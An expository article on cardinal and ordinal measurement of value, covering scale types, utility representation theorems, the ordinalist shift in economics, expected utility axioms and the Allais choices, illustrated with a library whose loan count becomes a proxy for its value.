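# Cardinal and ordinal measurement of value, and the problem of maximising a proxy

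## What does it mean to put a number on value?

Cardinal and ordinal measurement are two ways of assigning numbers to how good things are. An ordinal measure only ranks outcomes from better to worse, while a cardinal measure also shows how much better one outcome is than another. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long disagreed about which suits value. In practice, people who want more of something valuable often pursue a numerical proxy for it, such as a count or a score, which can rise when the value does not.

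At the public library in Palm Desert, California, circulation (the number of items borrowed) rose by 19% in 2025-26 and the number of cardholders by 60%, according to The Palm Desert Post's *Library sees sharp growth in use at temporary home* (2026). Was it a better year than the one before? If so, how much better: 19%, 60%, or some other figure? And does the number of loans measure the library's value at all, or only how much people borrowed? These are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse when a figure goes up. A reader can be sure that the year was better without knowing by how much, and knowing the exact number of loans does not settle whether it was better.

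### Scales and permitted transformations

A value ordering is a ranking of outcomes as better, worse or equally good, with no information about how much better. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. "Utility" here refers only to these numbers, not to pleasure or usefulness. Suppose the library's trustees rank three years, with 2023 the worst and 2025 the best. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 form a utility function for that ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 100. If the trustees have supplied only a ranking, neither set is more accurate, and the 100 is not evidence that 2025 was much better than the other years.

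What we can infer from a set of numbers depends on the type of scale. The standard classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946), and it grew out of a dispute about measuring sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether sensations such as perceived loudness could be measured, and its members' views had barely changed by the end. One member held that a quantitative law of sensation was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add one sensation to another. The same worry arises for value, since we can't add the value of two good years the way we add the lengths of two rods, by laying them end to end.

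Stevens defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and held that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale can be identified by its permitted transformations, which are the changes one could make to the numbers without losing the information they represent. The more transformations a scale permits, the less information its numbers carry.

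| Scale | Example | Permitted transformation | A claim that survives | A claim that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any strictly increasing function | The second runner finished ahead of the third | The gap between first and second equals the gap between second and third |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | x becomes ax + b, with a > 0 | The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C | 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C |
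| Ratio | Length | x becomes ax, with a > 0 | This shelf is twice as long as that one | The length of this shelf is more than 50 |
| Absolute | A count of loans | None, except leaving x as it is | The library made exactly 119,000 loans | No claim about the number fails |

If the places in the race are relabelled 1, 2 and 10, the runners stay in the same order, but the gaps between the numbers are no longer equal. Converting the three temperatures from 10, 20 and 30°C to Fahrenheit gives 50, 68 and 86. The two rises are still equal, at 18 degrees each, but 68 is not twice 50, because each scale sets its zero by convention and ratios depend on the zero. Length has a real zero, so only the unit is a matter of choice. A two-metre shelf is about 79 inches long, so whether its length is "more than 50" depends on the unit.

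Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning that at least the ratios of differences mean something on them. The change from x to ax + b is a positive affine transformation. It multiplies every difference by the same a, and the a then cancels:

[(au₁ + b) − (au₂ + b)] / [(au₃ + b) − (au₄ + b)] = (u₁ − u₂) / (u₃ − u₄)

If the trustees' numbers formed an interval scale, the trustees could say that the improvement in 2025 was three times the improvement in 2024, but not that 2025 was three times as good as 2024.

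The absolute scale is a later addition. In 1946 Stevens put counts of eggs, pennies and apples among the ratio scales, and he separated them out only in 1959, as Eran Tal recounts in *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A count has a natural unit, one item, so there is no unit left to choose. (Stevens also listed nominal scales, where numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts. They carry no order and so are no help with value.)

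Writing down numbers that look cardinal does not make value cardinal. In *Basic Measurement Theory* (1962), Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes distinguish justifying the assignment of numbers from working out how far that assignment is unique. Representation theorems address the first task by deriving the numbers from conditions on the ranking.

### Which claims are meaningful

A claim about value is meaningful only if no permitted transformation of the scale changes whether it is true. Mayo-Wilson illustrates this with heights in *Measured Inference* (2025). "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" passes this test because switching from inches to centimetres does not change whether it is true, but "Ada is three taller than Boris" is meaningless without a unit.

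A claim can pass this test and still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the measurement theorist Fred Roberts, who observed that it is perfectly meaningful for him to say he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo. The claim is false in every unit of weight.

Comparing averages requires more than a ranking. Suppose an inspector grades two branches of a town's library in each of two years. The East branch gets 4 both times, and the West branch gets 1 and then 6, so East has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. Squaring the grades turns 1, 4 and 6 into 1, 16 and 36, which keeps them in the same order, but West now has the higher average, 18.5 against 16. If the inspector meant the grades only as a ranking, there is no fact about which branch did better on average. On an interval scale, grades can only be changed from x to ax + b, with a positive, so West's average of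 3.5a + b always stays below East's 4a + b.

Orderings can still sometimes settle a question about averages. Suppose Team A takes places 1, 2 and 6 in a cross-country race and Team B takes 3, 4 and 5. Team A has the better average place, 3 against 4, but if its last runner walked the final mile, it may well have the slower average time. If every runner on Team A had beaten every runner on Team B, Team A's average time would have to be faster whatever the gaps between runners, as Mayo-Wilson points out. Likewise, if the East branch's worse year outranked the West branch's better one, no relabelling of the grades could put West ahead.

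Statisticians still disagree about how strictly to apply all this. Stevens himself thought that means were, strictly speaking, improper for ordinal data, but conceded that researchers who calculate them anyway often get useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) that people who rely on Stevens's categories have never dealt with the original criticisms and ignore decades of later work on data analysis.

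Mayo-Wilson takes a middle position, which seems right for value too. In his example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they are with the company's policies on sexual harassment. The men average 3.2 and the women 2.1, and the difference is statistically significant. This is good evidence that men and women fill in the form differently, but it does not give the size of any difference in satisfaction, because satisfaction probably has no interval scale on which the seven ratings are evenly spaced. To predict something further, such as who is likely to leave, she needs data connecting the answers to that behaviour.

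### Counting loans and measuring value

Loan counts support arithmetic much better than satisfaction ratings do, though a library must first decide what counts as a loan. *Measuring Quality* (2007), a handbook by Roswitha Poll and Peter te Boekhorst for the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), counts a renewal if the reader asks for it but not if the computer makes it automatically. Such choices can change the count a good deal. According to the handbook, members of the Association of Research Libraries averaged 16.82 loans per student in 2005 without renewals and 29.01 with them. Once a library has settled on a rule, however, its count is exact and any arithmetic on it is legitimate.

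*Ohio leads the nation in library checkouts* (Smith and Sparber, 2026) reports that Ohio residents borrowed more than 13 items each in fiscal 2024, against a national average of 6.5. So Ohioans borrowed at least twice as much as the average American. The count is an exact measure of how much they borrowed, but it doesn't establish that the libraries did them twice as much good.

We need an assumption about how the number of loans, L, relates to the library's value, V, before we can infer one from the other. Suppose for now that V has a scale.

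- To infer that a year with more loans was a better year, V has to rise with L, and nothing else that affects V can have got worse by enough to cancel the gain.
- To infer that equal increases in loans are equal improvements, V has to be a linear function of L, V = aL + b.
- To infer that 19% more loans means 19% more value, b has to be zero as well.

The last assumption is a strong one, because loan figures alone don't determine how much value rises. Suppose a library's reading room and events would be worth as much as 100,000 loans even if it lent nothing, so that V = L + 100,000. If loans rise from 100,000 to 119,000, value rises from 200,000 to 219,000, or 9.5%. If instead each extra loan does slightly less good than the one before, with V = √L, the same increase in loans raises value by about 9.1%.

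This problem arises in psychology experiments. Geoffrey Loftus argued in 1978 that many memory experiments confuse the probability that a subject recalls something, which they record, with the strength of the memory. Mayo-Wilson illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Between an earlier and a later test, recall falls by about 0.25 in one group and about 0.08 in another, so the first group appears to forget faster. But if the relationship between memory strength and recall is nonlinear, strength may have fallen by 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, which would mean the second group forgot faster. Loftus showed that the inference is safe if recall is a linear function of memory strength.

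In that example, recall at least goes up whenever memory strength does, but it is doubtful that library loans go up whenever a library's value does. IFLA's handbook notes that shorter loan periods will probably increase the number of loans and renewals, which has no obvious benefit for anyone. Maine State Library's *Does Your Library Count?* therefore tells librarians to allow for different loan periods before they compare totals. Loan counts also miss other ways people use a library. The university library in Münster found 0.6 uses of material inside the building for every loan, and Phillips, in *Borrowing and beyond* (2026), describes a boom in events at English public libraries. IFLA itself says that heavy use does not prove that users benefited.

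Libraries count loans mostly because the good they do is so difficult to measure directly. Crawford (2016), in *Developing a Measure of Library Goodness*, draws on a 1973 article in which R. H. Orr separated two questions: "How good is the service?" and "How much good does it do?" Orr thought that more resources make a library more capable, that a more capable library gets more use if the demand is there, and that more use does more good. Resources and use are easy to measure, so use serves as a surrogate for the good done. This is a reasonable argument for treating loans as evidence, but it rests on a causal claim that has to be checked by studying libraries and their readers. The scale type of the loan count has no bearing on that claim.

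### Maximisers, true utility and proxies

Choosing by loans is different from treating them as evidence. Suppose the council instructs the library's director to get the loan figure as high as possible, and the director complies. The director is now a maximiser, an agent or process that picks the available option with the highest score on its objective. If the result of each option is certain, a maximiser needs only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the objective leaves its choice unchanged.

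True utility is the measure or ordering that reflects everything that matters in a given case. For the library, that would include what people learned and enjoyed, the reading room, the events and anything else the town has reason to care about. True utility may be only an ordering, and perhaps nobody has ever written it down.

A proxy is a simpler or more measurable objective that someone uses in place of true utility. The library's loan count was an ordinary statistic until the director began using it to make decisions, which made it a proxy. A proxy can be accurate as a count and still rank options differently from true utility. For example, halving the loan period will probably produce more loans than running a class for adults who are learning to read, even if the class has higher true utility. This difference in ranking makes proxy failure possible, in which maximising the proxy further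 lowers true utility.

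## When can a ranking be turned into numbers?

Any ranking of finitely many outcomes can be represented by numbers if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Economists usually state these as conditions on one person's preferences, but the mathematics depends only on the order, so it applies to a value ordering too.

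### Numbering a list

Suppose the library's trustees compare four ways to spend a grant. A new roof is best, a reading class and Sunday opening are equally good, and a café is worst. The trustees can number the options by counting how many of the others each one is better than. The café gets 0, the class and Sunday opening get 1 each, and the roof gets 3.

This method works for any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set. If x is better than y, then by transitivity x is better than everything y is better than. Since x is also better than y itself, its count is at least one higher. If x and y are equally good, they are better than exactly the same options, so their counts are equal. Completeness rules out any other case. The jump from 1 to 3 in the example comes only from the tie.

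Both conditions are necessary. If the roof were better than the class, the class better than the café and the café better than the roof, the roof's number would have to be higher than itself. If the roof and the class were incomparable, any numbers we gave them would still add a comparison, because either one number would be higher or the two would be equal.

Transitivity must hold for ties as well as for strict preferences. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is about the right sum for a project. She prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between either of them and $1,080. If "no preference" means a tie, then $950 and $955 must both have the same number as $1,080, even though she prefers $955 to $950. This is a serious problem for a theory of what people feel, but less serious for a value ordering, because her failure to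 see a difference between $950 and $1,080 doesn't show that they are exactly equally good.

A ranking of an infinite set can also be turned into numbers if the set is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a list (first, second, third and so on), even one that never ends. Fishburn numbers the members one at a time, because an option may beat infinitely many others, and counting how many it beats then no longer works. The first member gets 0. If the mth member is better than all the earlier ones, it gets m, and if it is worse than all of them, it gets −m. If it ties with an earlier member, it gets the same number. If it falls between two earlier members, it gets a fraction between their numbers, which always exists.

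Newspapers often rank countries at the Olympics by gold medals and use silver medals only to break ties. If G is the number of golds and S the number of silvers, G + S/(S + 1) is a utility function for this ranking, and would be even if there were no limit to the number of medals. A country with two golds and a million silvers gets slightly less than 3, so it ranks below a country with three golds and no silvers, which gets exactly 3.

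### An ordering that no numbers fit

The medal table is a lexicographic ordering, named after the way dictionaries order words, by the first letter and then by the second. The same rule can order the points of the plane, where both coordinates can be any real number. One pair is better than another if its first coordinate is larger, or if the first coordinates are equal and its second coordinate is larger. This ordering is complete and transitive, and applying it only requires comparing numbers, but no utility function represents it. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* sets out the standard proof for students, which assumes that a utility function u exists and derives a contradiction.

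1. For every real number a, the pair (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1). The numbers between them form an interval that belongs to a.
2. If b is greater than a, then (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), so b's interval lies entirely above a's. No two of these intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Since the intervals do not overlap, each real number a has a different rational number in its interval.
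4. There would then have to be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers, and there are not.

The last step is Georg Cantor's proof that the reals, unlike the rationals, cannot be put in a list. The rationals can be listed, for example, in order of the size of numerator plus denominator. But given any list of real numbers written as decimals, we can construct a new decimal, using only the digits 1 and 2, whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth entry. The new number differs from every entry, so it is not on the list.

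The medal formula worked because there are gaps between whole numbers of golds, and all the possible numbers of silvers fit inside a gap. If a country could win 2.5 golds, the formula would give it a score of 2.5, less than the 2.9 it gives a country with two golds and nine silvers.

So a definite ordering need not correspond to amounts of anything. If each pair contained a real-numbered amount of goodness, and better pairs contained more, those amounts would be a utility function, but this ordering has none. Having a utility function doesn't show that such amounts exist either, since nobody thinks the utility function G + S/(S + 1) measures a quantity of sporting merit that countries possess.

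Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises a finance textbook by Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function. According to Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, a complete and transitive ranking can always be represented by vectors (strings of real numbers) compared lexicographically. In the lexicographic ordering of the plane, each pair is already such a vector. Varma points out that for some orderings even a countably infinite string is too short.

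### The general condition and Debreu's theorem

A utility function can represent an ordering of any set if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive and the set has a countable order-dense subset. Such a subset is a countable list of outcomes such that, whenever y is better than x, some outcome on the list is at least as good as x and at most as good as y.

Such a list is enough because we can use it to give each outcome a score. For the nth member of the list, an outcome gets 1/2ⁿ points if it is better than that member, half as many if they are equally good, and none if it is worse. Its score is the total of these points, which is never more than 1. If y is better than x, then y gets at least as many points as x for every member of the list, and more for the member that lies between them, so y has the higher score.

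The lexicographic plane has no such list. Anything between (a, 1) and (a, 2) must have a as its first coordinate, so the list would need a separate member for every real number. Fishburn concedes that the condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation, and in practice economists rely on continuity instead.

An ordering is continuous if small enough changes to two outcomes never reverse a strict ranking between them. The lexicographic ordering is not continuous. It ranks (1, 2) above (1, 1), but lowering the first coordinate of (1, 2) by any amount reverses the ranking. Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that every complete, transitive and continuous ordering of bundles of goods has a continuous utility function.

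When more of each good is always better, a simple way to give a bundle of two goods a number is to compare it with bundles that contain equal amounts of both, starting from (0, 0) and moving up through (1, 1) and (2, 2). At first these are worse than the original bundle, but eventually they are better. Continuity rules out a sudden switch, so some bundle (t, t) ties with the original, and t can be the original's number. For instance, if bundles are better the larger the product of their two amounts, then (2, 8) ties with (4, 4) and gets the number 4.

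Continuity is sufficient for a utility function to exist, but not necessary, since an ordering with a single sudden jump can still have a utility function with a jump in it. Ethicists disagree about whether any real goods are like the coordinates of the lexicographic plane, where no amount of one makes up for any loss of the other.

### From measured pleasure to order alone

Early writers on utility thought it came in amounts. Jeremy Bentham proposed the faintest distinguishable pleasure as a unit, and in the 1880s the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest perceptible increment of pleasure. William Stanley Jevons and other economists of the 1870s built their theory of prices on marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good. Moscati argues in *Measuring Utility* that these economists took measurement to mean finding a unit and stating ratios to it, as with length.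 On his account, an interval scale would not have satisfied them, so they were not cardinalists in the modern sense. In *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, Moscati (2013) dates the idea of utility as an interval scale to between 1909 and 1944. Many economists gave up on measuring utility at all during the same period.

Edgeworth also helped make his own unit unnecessary by drawing indifference curves, each of which joins all the bundles that a person finds equally good. Irving Fisher, an American economist, used them in his doctoral thesis, published in 1892, to show that a theory of choice needs only the ratio between the marginal utilities of two goods, which is the slope of the curve. *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility* (Dimand, 2023) recounts that Fisher called the introduction of psychology into economics "inappropriate and vicious"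 and named Edgeworth as an offender. Edgeworth still reviewed the thesis enthusiastically.

In the following decade, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto drew the general conclusion that we can work out a person's ranking of bundles from the utility she gets from each, but can't work back from the ranking to the utilities. We could number her successive indifference curves 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and her behaviour would fit both series equally well. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, explain his argument and rebuild the theory of demand on it.

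### Why demand needs only the order

Suppose a woman has £60 a month to spend on cinema tickets at £10 and paperbacks at £5. Her utility function is xy, where x is the number of tickets and y the number of paperbacks. The table lists some bundles that cost exactly £60, with their utility measured by xy and by its natural logarithm.

| Tickets (x) | Paperbacks (y) | xy | ln(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
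| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2.30 |

She buys three tickets and six paperbacks under either utility function. The logarithm is strictly increasing, so it leaves every indifference curve where it was and changes only the number attached to it. The same holds for any prices, any budget and any strictly increasing transformation. The bundle with the highest number before the change still has the highest number afterwards, so the particular numbers on the curves don't help explain what she buys.

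The marginal utilities do change. At her chosen bundle, the marginal utility of a ticket is y = 6 on the function xy, and that of a paperback is x = 3. On the logarithm they are 1/3 and 1/6. But their ratio is 2 in both cases, the same as the ratio of the prices. Hicks and Allen call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. It is the rate at which extra paperbacks would just make up for lost tickets, for very small changes, and we can define it without mentioning utility.

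They had to reformulate some familiar principles in the same way. Earlier economists explained demand partly by diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Whether this is true of the woman's tickets depends on the function we choose. If she has six paperbacks, each extra ticket adds 6 to xy, but it adds less to the logarithm of xy than the last ticket did. Hicks and Allen replaced the principle with one about substitution. If she has four tickets and six paperbacks and gives up tickets one at a time, she needs 2 more paperbacks to make up for the first, 4 for the second and 12 for the third. These figures come from a single indifference curve, xy = 24, and are the same whatever number we attach to it.

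The accepted definition of complementary goods also failed. Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. The functions xy, ln(xy) and −1/(xy) all rank bundles of tickets and paperbacks in the same order, but the two goods are complementary under the first, neither under the second, and competitive under the third.

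### What the order leaves out

The argument covers choices between outcomes that are certain, and its conclusion is about demand. Edgeworth replied that economists also had theories of public finance and of settling industrial disputes, which depended on measurable utility. The clearest case is taxation, where he held that a just tax should take the same amount of utility from each taxpayer. To apply that rule, an official has to compare how much utility different people lose.

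Even for one person, a ranking doesn't determine the sizes of gains and losses, just as finishing places don't determine the gaps between runners. In the table, moving from one ticket to two raises xy by 6, and moving from two to three raises it by 2, so the first improvement looks three times as large as the second. Measured by the logarithm, it looks about four times as large.

Hicks and Allen answered that economists could keep Edgeworth's doctrines as a special case of a more general theory by adding "a particular ethical postulate". This usefully makes the extra assumption explicit. But a postulate strong enough to yield equal sacrifice in taxation must itself involve the sizes of gains and losses, so it reintroduces the cardinal information.

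Several economists who helped develop the ordinal theory still wanted that information. Fisher and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch spent years trying to measure the marginal utility of money, partly to find out whether a progressive income tax was just. They looked for a class of goods whose marginal utility did not depend on how much a person had of anything else, but never found one. Dimand concludes that the move to ordinal utility strengthened the theory of demand but weakened the basis for welfare economics, the study of which policies make people better off.

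Cooter and Rappoport (1984), in *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?*, go further and argue that economists had started to ask different questions, so the change was not scientific progress on the old ones. Many adopted the standard of Pareto optimality. A situation is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. By that standard, taking £100 from a millionaire to buy medicine for a sick child is not an improvement, because the millionaire loses.

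The ordinalists proved that demand under certainty does not depend on how much better one bundle is than another. The cardinalists seem right to reply that there could still be a fact about how much better it is. Similarly, race officials can award medals from the finishing order alone, though every runner also has a time. But a stopwatch measures those times, and cardinalists still need a way to measure value, such as a method for comparing one improvement with another.

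## What makes differences in value measurable?

A ranking of outcomes does not determine the size of the gaps between them, but three other kinds of ranking can yield a cardinal scale if they meet certain conditions. We can rank lotteries, which give stated outcomes with stated probabilities. We can rank changes, judging that one would be a greater improvement than another. We can also rank combinations of goods and see how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. None of these rankings requires anybody to put a number on how good something is.

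### Ranking lotteries

Suppose the library's trustees rank three plans. The best is A, a new branch, followed by B, a mobile library, and then C, which changes nothing. The branch needs planning permission, and applying for it would use up the money for the mobile library, so a failed application would leave the town with C. The trustees would rather apply if the chance of success is 0.8, but buy the mobile library if the chance is 0.6. At 0.7 they judge the two options equally good. If we assign 1 to A and 0 to C, it is natural to assign 0.7 to B.

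In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this method gives consistent results for all lotteries if the ranking of lotteries satisfies a few axioms. Write pX + (1 − p)Y for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. X and Y can themselves be lotteries, in which case we multiply out the probabilities. In a common modern version, the axioms are:

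- Ordering: the ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then for some probability p the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, and the reverse also holds, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity fails if some good is so important that no risk of losing it is worth taking for a lesser gain. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, never changes which of the two is better.

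The proof that Denti (2015) gives in *Expected Utility*, a set of lecture notes, turns the trustees' method into a general construction.

1. Give the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0.
2. Show that a higher chance of A is always better. Take chances of 0.8 and 0.5. An 0.8 chance of A is better than C, by independence, because it swaps most of C for something better. A 0.5 chance of A amounts to a 5/8 chance of the 0.8 lottery and a 3/8 chance of C. By independence again, this is worse than having the 0.8 lottery for certain.
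3. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between A and C. By step 2, only one chance of A will do. That chance is the outcome's utility.
4. To find the utility of any other lottery, replace each prize by the lottery between A and C that is equally good, which independence allows. An even chance of A or B becomes a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of A. This is the average of 1 and 0.7.

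The utility of a lottery is therefore its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by the probability of that prize. One lottery is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

Denti also shows how to assign utilities when there is no best outcome. If a plan D is better than A, and A is as good as an even chance of D or C, then D gets a utility of 1/0.5, or 2. With infinitely many outcomes, utilities can rise without limit. The mathematicians Herstein and Milnor showed in 1953 that a weaker form of independence is enough for the theorem. It requires only that if X and Y are equally good, a coin toss between X and Z is as good as a coin toss between Y and Z.

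We are free to choose only the zero and the unit of the utility scale. Suppose another function, v, also ranks every lottery correctly by its expected value. Let b be v(C), and let a be v(A) − v(C). Since B is as good as a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, v(B) must be 0.7(a + b) + 0.3b, which is 0.7a + b. The same reasoning applies to every other outcome, so v = au + b, a positive affine transformation of u. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives computer-checked proofs of both parts of the theorem, that the utilities exist and that they are unique up to such a transformation.

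The table compares the original utilities with a permitted transformation, 10u + 50, and with one that is not permitted, u².

| | u | 10u + 50 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 57 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gain from B to A | 0.3 | 3 | 0.51 |
| Gain from C to B | 0.7 | 7 | 0.49 |
| B divided by A | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Expected value of a 0.7 chance of A, otherwise C | 0.7 | 57 | 0.7 |

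In the first two columns, the gains are in the ratio 3 to 7, so trustees who could have B for certain should gamble on A only if the odds of success are better than 7 to 3. The claim that "B is 70% as good as A" no longer holds after the change of scale, because it depends on giving C a utility of zero, which was only a convention. Squaring the utilities keeps the three plans in order, but it gives the application 0.7 and the mobile library 0.49, although the trustees judge them equally good.

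The uniqueness result shows that utilities are cardinal only among functions that score a lottery by the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. It does not settle whether such a function measures amounts of good. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery would keep the lotteries in the same order, but the new scores would generally not be averages of this kind.

### The Allais choices

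The proof relies most heavily on independence, which is also the axiom that critics have attacked most. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way that fits no assignment of utilities. The choices can be set up as a draw of one ticket from 100, with prizes in millions of dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
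| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer option 1, a certain million, to option 2, but prefer option 4 to option 3. Within each pair, the options differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets option 1 matches option 3 and option 2 matches option 4. So by independence, anyone who prefers option 1 to option 2 should also prefer option 3 to option 4. The expected utilities show the same conflict. Option 1 has a higher expected utility than option 2 only if 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and option 4 has a higher expected utility than option 3 only if 0.11u(1) is less than that sum.

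In *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space*, Caldini (2023) counts Allais among the main supporters of cardinal utility. Allais believed that the theories of taxation, insurance and political choice all needed it, but he rejected independence because he thought a reasonable person could care about certainty for its own sake. The American statistician Leonard Savage at first made the same choices as everyone else, but changed his mind after setting the options out by ticket, as in the table.

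Savage's table suggests an argument for the axiom. Only one ticket will be drawn. If it is one of tickets 12 to 100, the choice within each pair makes no difference, and if it is one of the first eleven, both pairs offer the same choice. It is hard to see how a prize on a ticket that was not drawn could affect which option is better. A defender of the common choices might reply that drawing ticket 1 is worse under option 2 than under option 4, since the loser has turned down a certain million and will regret it. That may well be true, but then the two outcomes differ, and the choices no longer violate independence. If any feeling about a gamble can count as part of its outcome, however, the axiom rules out very little.

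Allais's example is strong evidence that independence does not describe how people choose, but weaker evidence about which prospects are better. On that question, the argument from the single ticket seems more convincing, at least once the outcomes include any regret.

A theory of choice can give up independence and keep cardinal utility. Some theories let people give a probability more or less weight than its face value. If the trustees weight a 0.7 chance as 0.6, B's utility is 0.6, and the gains from B to A and from C to B are in the ratio 4 to 6. So the figure of 0.7 for B's utility depends on taking probabilities at face value.

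### Ranking improvements

Caution can also affect the figure. *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) reviews a long-standing complaint that lottery utilities don't separate how strongly someone prefers an outcome from how she feels about risk. If the trustees dislike risk, they might insist on a 0.7 chance of A even though B is only halfway from C to A in value. One way to avoid this is to ask directly which improvement is greater, without involving risk.

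Ragnar Frisch proposed axioms for such comparisons in 1926, but he wrote in French for a Norwegian mathematical journal, and few economists noticed. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange showed that if a utility function represents both a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of the differences between them, the only other functions that represent both are its positive affine transformations. Lange did not show when such a function exists, but the Austrian mathematician Franz Alt did so in 1936, using seven axioms. Caldini says that Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet probably didn't know of Alt's paper, which was in German, when they published eleven axioms of their own in 1955. *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (Köbberling 2006) derives all the earlier results as corollaries of simpler and more general ones.

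In *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory*, Hosoya (2021) reduces Alt's list to three axioms on a complete and transitive ranking of improvements. Alt wrote [y → x] for the improvement from y to x.

- Consistency: x is at least as good as y exactly when, from any starting point z, [z → x] is at least as great as [z → y].
- Crossover: [y → x] equals [w → z] exactly when [z → x] equals [w → y].
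- Continuity: small enough changes to the outcomes never reverse a strict ranking of two improvements.

If the outcomes form a continuous range, these axioms hold if and only if there is a continuous utility function u such that [y → x] is at least as great as [w → z] exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w). The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Suppose the trustees are deciding how many hours a week to open the library, from 0 to 60. They judge that going from 0 hours to 20 is as great an improvement as going from 20 to 60. If 0 hours has a utility of 0 and 60 hours a utility of 1, then 20 hours has a utility of 0.5. They then split each half in the same way, and find that going from 0 to 8 matches going from 8 to 20, and that going from 20 to 36 matches going from 36 to 60. So 8 hours has a utility of 0.25 and 36 hours a utility of 0.75. By repeating this, they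 can measure the utility of any number of hours as precisely as they like.

Diminishing marginal utility lost its definite meaning when economists kept only the order of utilities, and comparisons like these restore it. A utility function is concave if its graph never bends upwards, so that each further unit adds no more than the one before. Hosoya proves that u is concave exactly when, for any x and y, going halfway from x to y is at least as great an improvement as going the rest of the way. On the trustees' scale, the first 30 hours are a greater improvement than the next 30.

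Crossover is the axiom that lets us add improvements together. The two middle steps, from 8 to 20 hours and from 20 to 36, illustrate what it requires. Both have a size of 0.25 on the scale, but the trustees never compared them. If they did, and judged the step from 20 to 36 to be greater, then both halves of the change from 20 to 60 would be greater than either half of the change from 0 to 20. No utility function could fit those answers, because the trustees also judged the two whole changes equal.

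The economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1938 that there is "absolutely no a priori reason" why someone's comparisons should add up. Gerasimou agrees, and gives an example with four outcomes, a, b, c and d, from best to worst. Someone judges the step from d to c to be the smallest improvement, the step from c to b to be greater, and the step from b to a to be greater still. If improvements add up, going from c to a must be a greater improvement than going from d to b, because both include the step from c to b, and the remaining step from b to a is greater than the one from d to c. But this person judges going from d to b to be the greater improvement, which Gerasimou finds perfectly reasonable. His own theory gives a number to each improvement, and requires only that the number for an improvement made of two steps be at least as great as the number for each step. It need not be their sum,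 so the numbers carry only ordinal information.

If "a greater improvement" means a larger gain in value, she has made a mistake, because going from d to b gains exactly as much as going from d to c and then from c to b. But a sceptic about cardinal value would deny that value comes in amounts. If the phrase means a stronger preference, she may not have made a mistake, because nothing guarantees that strengths of preference add up. We also need a way to observe those strengths. Gerasimou lists several candidates, including what people say, how much they would pay, how quickly they choose and how often they make the same choice. These measures can give odd results. If we measure strength of preference by how often someone makes the same choice, a person who always takes $5 over nothing and always takes $5,000 over nothing must value the two sums equally.

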